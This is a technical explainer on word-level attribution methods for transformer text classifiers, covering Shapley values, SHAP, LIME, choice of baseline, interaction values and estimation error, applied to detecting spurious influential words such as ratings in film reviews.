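# Word-level attribution in transformer text classifiers and the detection of spurious influential words

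## Text classifiers, tokens and word scores

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list. It might label film reviews positive or negative, or online comments toxic or harmless. Many of the most accurate classifiers are transformers, neural networks that compute a representation of each word that depends partly on the words around it. A typical one has a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and no one can tell why it made a decision just by reading them. Word-level attribution methods partly explain a single decision by giving each word a score that indicates how far it pushed the classifier towards its answer. Developers use these scores mainly for debugging, especially to find words that influence a classifier but have nothing to do with its task.

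Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The classifier was based on RoBERTa-large, a transformer of the BERT family, and labelled 95.9% of test reviews correctly. Ross and colleagues then used a second model to search for small edits that would reverse a prediction. One review praised the acting, characters and comic moments of a war film and ended with "7/10". Changing only the 7 to a 4 turned the prediction negative. They also examined 902 edits that altered at most 5% of a review, and counted which tokens the edits touched more often than their ordinary frequency would predict. In edits meant to produce a negative prediction, the tokens removed most disproportionately often were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", ahead of "enjoyable".

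Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) drew too strong a conclusion from such findings, for at least one such model, when they wrote in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that classifiers trained on IMDB "largely ignore the review text" if it contains a written rating. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 of the reviews and tested it on 100 others, all with a rating in the text. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Inverting it, so that 1 became 9, changed 34%, and writing a 1 into every positive review and a 10 into every negative one changed 38%. In most reviews, the other words outweighed a rating that contradicted them, but the model still relied heavily on the rating, since altering that one number could change about a third of its predictions. Deletion had less effect than inversion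 because it leaves other words that usually support the same prediction, whereas inversion makes the rating contradict them, so a word's apparent weight depends on what replaces it.

The test accuracy of 95.9% would not reveal that the classifier relies on ratings written in the reviews. The test reviews come from the same website as the training reviews and contain ratings in the same style, so reading the rating improves the test result. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang and colleagues took their labels from the stars or numbers that reviewers had awarded, so a rating left in the text gives away the label. Pang and Lee anticipated this problem in *Seeing stars* (2005) and removed explicit ratings from the texts beforehand, but this method only works for cues that someone has thought of.

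Counting which words go with which labels in the training data finds more candidates, but it describes only the data, and learning what a classifier relies on requires examining the classifier itself. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negations such as "never" in the second sentence go with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a given classifier may or may not use them. A rarer pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10. Removing it had no measurable effect on either of the two classifiers tested, though only 27 pairs were usable.

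### From text to class scores

Before a transformer processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The two common schemes are WordPiece, used by BERT, and byte-pair encoding (BPE), used by RoBERTa (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021, *More Than Words*). They generally keep common words whole and split unusual ones. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, from the newsletter Mindful Modeler, gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens: "Is", "this", "the", "Kr", "usty", "Kr", "ab" and "?". A score for "Krusty" therefore has to combine two tokens. Ratings raise a similar difficulty, since "3 out of 10" spans several tokens and the 3 alone gives little information about a film.

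The tokeniser also adds markers. For BERT-style models, it puts one at the start of the text and one at the end, so "I like this movie." becomes seven tokens: four words, a full stop and two markers. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from the others. After these layers, the start marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole text. A final linear layer uses it to compute one number per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest number.

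*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden tokens across a corpus of billions of words. In fine-tuning, developers add the small classification layer and continue training on labelled examples of the task. The model learns shortcuts such as relying on a rating in the text during fine-tuning, when it is first trained on the labels.

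### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

The raw numbers from the final layer are logits. They can take any value, and only the differences between them matter. Suppose the logits are a for positive and b for negative. The softmax function converts them into a probability:

p(positive) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

With logits a = 3.0 and b = 0.5, the probability of the first class is 0.924. Adding 100 to both logits leaves this probability unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. The log-odds of a class, ln(p / (1 − p)), also stay the same when the same number is added to every logit. With two classes, the log-odds of the first class equal a − b, which is 2.5 here. With more than two, the log-odds of a class are its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits.

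Log-odds range from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero at a probability of 0.5. Adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale, but changes the probability less when it is already near 0 or 1. Going from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 takes 2.2 units of log-odds, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes another 2.4, though the second increase in probability is less than a quarter as large. A word that adds strong evidence to an already confident prediction would therefore get a tiny score in probabilities but a fair-sized one in log-odds.

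SHAP's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* makes the same conversion with SHAP, a widely used attribution library, turning probabilities of 0.924 and 0.982 for two reviews into 2.50 and 3.98. The better reason for converting is the one above, that equal changes in the odds count equally. The reason given in the tutorial, that the conversion makes the word scores sum correctly to the output, is not quite right, because the scores add up on either scale. On the probability scale, the first review's scores sum to the difference between 0.437, the output with every word hidden, and 0.924.

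### Encoders and prompted generative models

BERT and similar models are encoders, which process text in both directions at once and return all class scores in one pass. GPT and Claude are generative models, which produce text one token at a time. A developer can use a generative model as a classifier by describing the labels in a prompt and instructing the model to choose one.

In principle, attribution also works for generative models. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for GPT-5), so an analyst can pick the token that names the label and explain its log probability. In practice, Mindful Modeler points out, some closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude, don't return these probabilities, and others return only the highest few. An analyst who sees only the chosen label will miss a word that lowers the label's probability from 0.99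 to 0.60. Attribution by repeated querying also needs at least a couple of hundred model calls per text, which becomes expensive over a whole dataset.

Fine-tuned encoders are still competitive with prompted generative models at text classification. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three encoders with prompted models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two sentiment and two topic datasets. The encoders matched and often beat the prompted models, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and delay. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), however, most prompted models equalled or surpassed a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, while fine-tuned encoders did better than most prompted models on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific written guidelines. Newer generative models have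 since replaced the ones in both comparisons, so the accuracy figures have probably shifted in favour of generative models.

*NeoMME* (2026) summarises the Ettin study, a fairer test of the two designs in which encoders and generative models shared the same shapes, data and training recipe. The encoders were better at classification and the generative models at producing text. Work on encoders continues, and *UltraBERT* (2026) describes one that matches RoBERTa-large at classification with 150 million parameters, less than half as many. For attribution, the main advantage of encoders is practical, since anyone with a copy of the model can query it as often as necessary and see its exact scores.

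### What a word score means

An attribution is a number that measures how much one token or word contributed to one prediction. The main difficulty is that it depends on what replaces the word when it is removed, as an example in the SHAP tutorial shows. A classifier gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16 for positive, a probability above 0.99. Replacing "like" and "this" with mask tokens, the placeholders used in pretraining BERT-style models, lowers the log-odds to 0.60, so together the two words seem to account for 4.56 units. Replacing them with an ellipsis lowers the log-odds only to 4.22, so the same words seem to account for less than one unit. The replacement is called the baseline, and a score has no definite meaning until the analyst has stated it. The example also leaves open how to divide the 4.56 units between "like" and "this", which can be done with Shapley values.

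Several methods, Shapley values among them, produce scores that obey a simple sum. Zafar and colleagues write it as

f(t) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_T

where f(t) is the model's output for a text of T tokens, φ₀ is its output when all the tokens are absent, and each remaining φ is the attribution of one token. A positive attribution raises the output and a negative one lowers it.

**Local and global scores.** A local score belongs to one occurrence of a word in one text. In the SHAP tutorial, one reviewer criticises a series for its "cheap cardboard sets" and stilted dialogue, and compares it unfavourably with "good TV sci-fi". The classifier labels the review positive, with an output of 0.924. The local score is +1.42 for "good" and −0.61 for the phrase about cardboard sets. A global score belongs to a word over a whole dataset, and can be, for instance, the average of all local scores for "good".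 An influential word has a global score that is large compared with its uncertainty.

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on, whether or not it looks sensible to people. The classifier misjudged the review, and relying on "good" out of context would explain the mistake, so a high score for "good" may be faithful even though it looks wrong in a complaint. A method that gave all the weight to the cardboard sets would look more reasonable but hide the fault. Faithfulness is hard to take for granted because methods can disagree. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to one prediction, and the word "eastwood" ranked highest under one and lowest under two others.

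A spurious word is an influential word that has no bearing on the task the label is meant to capture. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) gives a causal criterion, under which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change whether the label applies. The paper uses mentions of genre as an example. Horror films may get worse reviews on average, but replacing "horror" with "romance" does not make a negative review positive. "Excellent" may be just as influential, but it is not spurious because it expresses the sentiment that the label is meant to capture.

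It is harder to say whether written ratings are spurious. When Kaushik and colleagues paid people to reverse the sentiment of reviews, one common edit was to change the rating, for example from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. This suggests that the editors saw the rating as part of the opinion. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text that does not already contain the answer. This disagreement is about the task, and attribution cannot settle it. For a classifier that will be used on letters or social media posts, where ratings are rare, treating them as artifacts seems right.

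A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data from the training source but fails when the source changes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that a name correlated with a label. A classifier that relies on the name does well on reviews with the same pattern but makes errors when the actor appears in reviews with the other label.

**Overfitting** means learning chance patterns in the training sample that do not recur even in new data from the same source. Suppose "Tuesday" happens to occur in nine training reviews, eight of them positive. A classifier that treats the word as praise will be no more accurate for it on new reviews from the same site.

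To find such words in a working classifier, an analyst first scores the words of each text in a dataset, then combines these local scores into one global score per word. The analyst also estimates the uncertainty of each global score, because a word that occurs only three times can get a high average by chance. This leaves a list of influential words, most of which are usually legitimate. The analyst picks out the suspicious ones and tests them by editing them in real texts and checking how the predictions change, much as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did with the ratings.

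## How Shapley values divide a prediction among words

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what players earn together when some contribute more than others, or contribute only when certain others are present. For a text classifier, the players are the words of one text and the earnings are the classifier's output. The method also needs a value function v(S), which gives the output when only the words in the set S are present. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for the shapiq software library, takes the six words of "I really loved this amazing film" as players. Its v(S) is the score a BERT-family classifier gives the sentence when a [MASK] token replaces every word outside S.

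For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is the word's marginal contribution, the change in the output when it joins the words in S. The first bracket is a weight. Suppose someone adds the words to an empty text one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the words in S are already there when word i arrives. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a word makes on arrival, over all possible orders. Only the time of arrival varies, and each word always goes into its usual place in the sentence.

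Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms at once. The axioms assume that v(empty) is zero, which an analyst can ensure by subtracting φ₀, the output with every word absent, from every value of v.

Efficiency means that the scores of all the words add up to the output for the whole text. Symmetry means that two words get equal scores if they always make the same difference, whichever other words are present. The null player axiom means that a word that never changes the output gets a score of zero. Additivity means that if a developer adds the log-odds of two classifiers, each word's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the two classifiers. Additivity also applies to two outputs of one classifier. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between two logits, so a word's score in log-odds is its score for one logit minus its score for the other.

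The proof shows how the formula treats words that act together. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that any value function is a sum of simple games, each with a fixed value when all the words in a certain group are present and a value of zero otherwise. In each game, words outside the group receive zero by the null player axiom, while symmetry and efficiency divide the value equally among the group's members. By additivity, a word's Shapley value is its own separate effect plus an equal share of the effect of every group it belongs to.

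### A three-word example

Take an invented sentiment classifier and a text with three words that matter, "not", "good" and "Spielberg". The log-odds of a positive label depend on which of them are present:

| Words present | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| good | 2 |
| Spielberg | 1 |
| not, good | −2 |
| not, Spielberg | 0 |
| good, Spielberg | 3 |
| all three | −1 |

The full text has log-odds of −1, a probability of about 0.27, so the classifier labels it negative. Three words can arrive in six orders, and each order gives every word one marginal contribution:

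| Order of arrival | not | good | Spielberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, Spielberg | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| not, Spielberg, good | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| good, not, Spielberg | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| good, Spielberg, not | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| Spielberg, not, good | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Spielberg, good, not | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−2.5** | **0.5** | **1** |

The three averages sum to −1, as efficiency requires.

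Alone, "not" contributes −1 and "good" contributes 2, which sum to 1. The log-odds of "not good" are −2, and the difference of −3 is the interaction between the words. The word added second receives the whole −3, and each word is second in half of the orders, so each gets −1.5 on average. The Shapley values are therefore −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 for "not" and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "good".

The symmetry axiom requires this equal split, regardless of grammar. One could reasonably argue that "not" should carry the whole −3 because it does the reversing. The scores would then be −4, 2 and 1, which also sum to −1 but break the symmetry axiom. The Banzhaf value, an older alternative from the study of voting, gives every set of other words the same weight. It produces the same scores as the Shapley value here, and would differ only if three or more words interacted.

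"Spielberg" contributes 1 in every order because it does not interact with any other word. A director's name does not make a review positive, so this influence is spurious. The Shapley value measures the influence correctly but cannot show that it is spurious, since a relevant word such as "enjoyable" could also contribute 1 in every order. A ranking within one text can also mislead. The name scores twice as high as "good" here, although "good" has twice the effect when each stands alone. Over many reviews, the name would keep its score of 1, while the score of "good" would vary with the words around it.

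A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes each word in turn from the full text and records the change. It gives −4 for "not", −1 for "good" and 1 for "Spielberg". These scores sum to −4 instead of −1 because removing either "not" or "good" also removes their interaction, which is therefore counted twice. Scoring each word by the effect it has by itself gives −1, 2 and 1, which sum to 2 because the interaction is left out. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives a real IMDB sentence where this omission would matter, "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", which a classifier labelled negative. "Not" has no sentiment by itself, so its score under this method should be close to zero, even though the sentence would be praise without it.

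The example needed eight values of v, but a text of 20 words needs more than a million. For real reviews, analysts therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders or use KernelSHAP, which fits a regression to a sample of word sets.

### What an absent word is

The axioms determine how to divide v but not how to obtain it. Sarpong and Commey describe this as "often the most consequential modelling choice" and illustrate it with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If an absent input is set to 0, each input gets half of the output. If the baseline for the first input is 1 instead, the second input gets all of it. Both answers are valid because they compare the output against different baselines. The value function need not come from the model's predictions. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and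 Vision Transformers*, build one that takes less compute from attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others inside a transformer. The resulting scores satisfy the axioms for that substitute, but they describe the classifier only as well as the substitute does.

Most analysts run the classifier on altered texts and then have to decide what to put in place of a missing word. Deletion is the simplest choice, but it shortens the text, moves the later words to new positions, and can leave a fluent text with another meaning. When the deleted word is "not", this may be the comparison the analyst wants. Deleting only part of a unit is riskier. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50", where removing the 5 leaves "Age: 0", so it removes the field name and its value together. In a film review,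 the pieces of a split word, or the parts of a rating such as "7/10", can likewise be treated as a single player.

Replacing the word with [MASK] preserves the input's length and the positions of the other words. BERT-style models learn a meaning for this token during pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same case for a generative model trained to fill in masked tokens, which learns to treat [MASK] as "no information at this position". Models that generate text from left to right have no such token.

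Padding tokens, [PAD], normally fill up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the software masks them so that they don't affect the prediction. If an analyst replaces a word with an unmasked [PAD], the network receives a vector it never learned to interpret. The unknown token, [UNK], marks characters that the vocabulary cannot represent. It is rare in training because tokenisers can build almost any word from smaller pieces, so the network learns little about it either.

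Attention masking needs no substitute because it leaves the token in place and stops the other tokens from attending to it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, uses this method on the grounds that any replacement introduces a new signal. Infilling accepts a new signal as long as it is plausible. A language model proposes words for the gap, and the analyst averages the classifier's output over them, giving likelier words more weight.

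### Why masked texts are unfamiliar to the classifier

A word is equally likely to take any position in a random order, so the Shapley formula uses texts with anywhere from one word to all of them missing, and about half missing on average. Fine-tuning normally includes no such texts. Even BERT's pretraining hid only about 15% of the tokens, and it trained the model to predict words rather than labels.

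Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use an extreme case to show how masking can make attributions depend on chance. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and an analyst explains each prediction by comparing the output for the word with the output for a lone [MASK]. No training example contained a lone [MASK], so the output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. These factors affect every score, so another training run on the same data could learn the same things about every word and still produce different attributions.

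Hase and colleagues accept that the classifier really does give that output for that input. They object that people expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier has learned about the word from data, and a score that depends on the random seed also reflects something else. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a related fault, a systematic lean towards certain labels when parts of the input are missing. If a text full of [MASK] tokens leans negative, the words in a positive review must account for a larger change in output, so their scores rise for a reason unrelated to the words themselves. In the SHAP tutorial the output for the fully hidden text was nearly neutral, but training does not guarantee this.

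Hase and colleagues tested which replacements for removed tokens disturb a classifier least. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (film-review phrases), with ten random seeds each. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least with attention masking and [MASK], which beat the next method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Replacing a token's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on SST-2, and infilling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

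Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is, and it probably makes infilled text seem more unfamiliar than it is. If "dull" is removed from "a dull film", a language model may well fill the gap with "great". The new text is natural and the classifier correctly labels it positive, but this counts as an error because the original label was negative. Comparisons between [MASK], deletion and zeros don't have this problem, since none of them adds new evidence.

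As a remedy, Hase and colleagues also propose training the classifier on incomplete texts. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label but only 5 to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points, and almost removed the differences between replacement methods. The remedy suits a developer who has not yet trained the classifier, but it is less useful for auditing one already in service, because the retrained classifier is a different model and may rely on different words.

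### When infilling restores the missing word

A more basic flaw of infilling is that the likeliest replacement for a removed word is often the word itself. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found this in *Double Trouble* when they tested input marginalisation, which removes one word at a time, lets BERT fill the gap, and scores the word by the difference between the original output and the average output for the filled texts. BERT's likeliest filling was the removed word for 49% of the tokens in SST, a collection of film-review sentences; 59% in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations; and 65% in MultiRC, a reading test with passages of about 300 tokens. Longer texts make a missing word easier to guess.

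When BERT replaces a removed word with the same word, the classifier's output doesn't change, which pulls the word's score towards zero. If BERT gives the original word a probability of q, only the remaining 1 − q of the average can differ from the original output, so the score can be at most 1 − q on the probability scale. In the cases where BERT restored the word, q averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, so this limit was less than 0.2 on average. In a positive review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the word's score could not exceed about 0.02, however heavily the classifier relied on it.

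Pham and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the last layer of the classifier with random numbers. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero in all three replacements, because each word is almost certain given the other two. These scores depend on BERT's ability to guess words and hardly at all on the classifier. This is a serious fault in a search for spurious words, because fixed phrases and names are easy to guess and are also common sources of spurious influence.

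Input marginalisation had earlier seemed better than its rivals partly because of how its inventors tested it. Such tests remove the highest-scoring words and measure how quickly the classifier loses confidence. When Pham and colleagues ran the test on SST-2 with BERT replacing the removed words, infilling gave the best scores. When the test deleted the words instead, deletion came first and infilling last. Each method does best when the test removes words the same way the method does. In a fairer test, Pham and colleagues deleted the top 10% of words from all the texts and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 74.6% using deletion's scores and to 76.2% using infilling's, so the words deletion ranked highest were slightly more important. The methods did not differ significantly when 20% or 30% of the words were removed.

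These results concern the removal of one word, and deleting a single token lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs, deletes about half of the tokens, and this lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Some of that loss is natural, since half of the evidence is gone, but some of it probably comes from the broken text. LIME with BERT's fillings found more important words than plain LIME in the retraining test, though its scores agreed no better with the words that people had marked as important. Shapley values also depend on texts with many gaps, so fluent fillings could improve them more than they improve leave-one-out, but whether Shapley values should use such fillings depends on a wider dispute.

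### Independent or conditional replacement

Infilling chooses missing words that fit the remaining ones, which statisticians call conditional replacement. Marginal, or interventional, replacement draws the missing words without regard to the rest, for example by copying them from other reviews. Fixed baselines such as [MASK] can be grouped with marginal replacement because they don't depend on the remaining words either. Conditional and marginal replacement would be equivalent if the words in a text were statistically independent, but words in a text always depend on one another to some degree.

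Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the simplest case where independent and conditional replacement disagree. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and always equal to each other. It outputs the first input and ignores the second. Suppose both are 1. With neither input known, the average output is 1/2. With independent replacement, keeping only the second input leaves the average at 1/2, so the second input gets zero and the first gets the remaining 1/2. With conditional replacement, keeping only the second input means the first must also be 1, so the average output rises to 1. Each input then gets 1/4, although the model never uses the second.

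Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the log-odds for "Spielberg" and ignores "Steven", and the two almost always occur together. Shapley values with independent replacement give about 1 to "Spielberg" and 0 to "Steven". With conditional replacement, each gets about 0.5, because a language model can restore the surname from "Steven" alone. Leave-one-out with infilling would give both words zero, since the model can predict either name from the other. Averaging over all sets of words, as Shapley values do, therefore partly corrects the flaw that Pham and colleagues found, but it gives some of the credit to a word that has no effect.

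Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, so to learn what one input does, an analyst should change it and leave the others alone. Conditional replacement mixes that input's effect with the effects of other inputs that vary with it. Critics usually reply that independent replacement produces combinations that could never occur, and that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. This objection has some merit for text, since words copied at random from other reviews produce nonsense.

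Defenders of conditional replacement also deny that crediting an unused input is a mistake. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) quotes the view that such scores measure a model's dependence on the information in a feature, "rather than its algebraic dependence". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers want indirect influence to count, for instance when a model no longer uses a sensitive attribute but still uses others that reveal it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that conditional values are also harder to estimate, because estimating them requires modeling how all the features depend on each other.

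Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between conditional and independent scores depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from health survey data and left out body mass index. Conditional scores still gave the index some importance, because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They then compared the scores on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and hypothetical applicants lowered their risk by moving their highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell far more when the features were ranked by independent scores. This was almost bound to happen, because a feature's independent score in a linear model is exactly the amount that such a change removes. In the second task, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response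 to a drug, and the aim was to find those genes. Conditional scores found more of them, because they also gave importance to genes that the model had not used but that correlated with one it had.

Looking for spurious words in a classifier is much more like the loan task, because the developer wants to know which words change the predictions. If "Steven" got a high score, the developer would test it and find that removing it changes nothing. Worse, sharing the credit halves the score of "Spielberg", so the developer might miss it. Independent replacement is therefore the better choice. For an encoder, [MASK] or attention masking is a reasonable default. Both still create unfamiliar texts, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with another baseline for any word that looks suspicious.

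### What one number per word leaves out

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a single score per word doesn't show how words interact. In the three-word example, "not" has a score of −2.5, but removing it would raise the log-odds by 4, from −1 to 3. The scores divide the classifier's output for one text and don't reliably predict its output for another.

Shapley interaction values keep the joint effects separate. For two words i and j and a set S of other words, the interaction is

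v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

and the interaction value is an average of this quantity over all sets S. For "not" and "good" it is −3, whether or not "Spielberg" is present, and for the other two pairs it is zero. The output of −1 then breaks down into −1 for "not", 2 for "good", 1 for "Spielberg" and −3 for the pair "not" and "good". This version matches the table of values exactly, and it shows plainly that the name acts alone.

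*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) applied one form of Shapley interaction values, which score sets of words, to a hundred film-review texts and a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer. The strong word pairs it found included negations. Definitions of these values weight the sets differently and agree only in part. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compared some of them on a review whose writer remembers watching the film *Satya* for the first time and being "completely blown away". Three definitions gave the pair "blown" and "away" similar values, between 0.29 and 0.35. Under one of them, the next strongest pair was "the" and "first", which is missing from Faith-Shap's own list of the top fifteen effects. Faith-Shap also gave the title "Satya" alone 0.21, more than the 0.15 it gave "blown", which suggests that the film's name was influencing the classifier.

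The number of pairs is the main practical obstacle. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs, and most are of no interest. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) found that in language models the average interaction between two tokens weakens steadily with distance, so an analyst can begin with neighbouring words. It also makes sense to compute single-word scores first and examine pairs only for words that stand out.

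Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) make a more general criticism in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They prove that, except in trivial cases, a transformer cannot represent an additive model, in which every token has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of the weights. This is because attention combines the tokens' vectors as a weighted average. If a text consists of "perfect" repeated several times, the average of the identical vectors is the same vector however many there are, so the output stays the same. An additive model would add the weight of "perfect" with each repetition.

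The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. With them, a transformer could in principle count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that undoing the averaging for every possible text would be far too hard to learn, and they tested this on ordinary models with positional embeddings. They generated texts from a vocabulary of ten words with fixed weights and drew the labels from the resulting log-odds. After training on these texts, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated, while a simple network without attention learned the sums fairly well. Shapley values for the transformers were above the true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones.

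The Shapley values still describe the classifier correctly. If the classifier outputs c when a word appears one or more times and zero when it is absent, symmetry and efficiency give each of n copies a score of c/n. This divides the transformer's output fairly, and the mismatch arises because the transformer did not learn the rule behind the data. The result matters to anyone who compares scores between texts, because a word that the classifier treats in the same way can score high in a short review and low in a long one that repeats it.

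As a remedy, Leemann and colleagues propose a model with two scores per token, which they call SLALOM. Each token has a value w, the log-odds it would produce alone, and an importance s, which sets its share when other tokens are present:

log-odds = Σ αᵢ wᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, and "awful" has a value of −3 and an importance of 3. "Awful" then gets 95% of the weight, and the two words together have log-odds of about −2.8. In a real film review, "the" also had a positive value but very little importance, and a single score cannot express that distinction.

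When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the effect with up to 70% lower squared error than the next best method. It has no clear advantage for ranking words. After they combined its two scores into one, SLALOM and SHAP tied on average in a test that depends only on how the words are ranked. A fast version of SLALOM took 2 seconds per text, while SHAP took nearly 12.

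SLALOM's output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. In the three-word example, "not good" has log-odds of −2, which is below both "not" at −1 and "good" at 2, so no choice of importances can produce it. SLALOM can describe how a long text dilutes each word's effect, but an analyst still needs interaction values to describe a negation that reverses the meaning of the word next to it.

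## Estimating Shapley values and the error this leaves

The exact Shapley formula requires the classifier's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of a text's n words. A BERT classifier on a fast graphics processor takes roughly a sixtieth of a second per subset. At that speed, a 20-word sentence would take about five hours, and no computer could finish a 200-word review, which has about 10⁶⁰ subsets. Shapley values estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand subsets contain sampling error, which can be large enough to change which words seem to matter.

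### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. The analyst draws a random order of the words, starts from the fully masked text, restores the words one at a time in that order, and records how much the output changes at each step. After m orders, a word's estimated score is the average of its m recorded changes. Each order takes about n runs of the classifier for a text of n words. The changes along any order sum to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the masked text, so the scores have the correct sum even after one order, and a correct sum is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

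In the three-word example, "Spielberg" contributes 1 in every order, so a single order gives its exact score. "Good" contributes 2 if it arrives before "not" and −1 if it arrives after. Its true score is 0.5, but the average is negative 19% of the time with five random orders and 5% of the time with 25. Sampling error comes from interactions between words, so a name that raises the positive score by the same amount in any context needs far fewer samples than a word whose effect depends on other words.

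Running each order in reverse as well improves the estimate and takes little extra computation. "Good" is then added once before "not" and once after, and its average contribution is exactly 0.5. Reversal cancels all the error from interactions between two words, leaving only the error from interactions among three or more.

### From LIME to KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a linear regression to the classifier's outputs for copies of the text with random words removed:

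v(S) ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢ, summed over the words i in S

The copies closest to the original text get the most weight, and each word's coefficient β is its score. How well these scores find words planted in a model has to be tested by experiment, but in theory they depend heavily on the weighting. In the three-word example, weighting all eight subsets equally gives the Shapley values, which are −2.5 for "not", 0.5 for "good" and 1 for "Spielberg". Putting nearly all the weight on the full text and the copies with one word missing gives the leave-one-out scores, which are −4, −1 and 1. The sign of the score for "good" therefore depends on a setting with no obviously right value. The fitted output also need not match the model's output. With equal weights, it is −0.25 for the full text, while the true output is −1.

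KernelSHAP keeps the regression but removes the arbitrary choice. It gives each subset S the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

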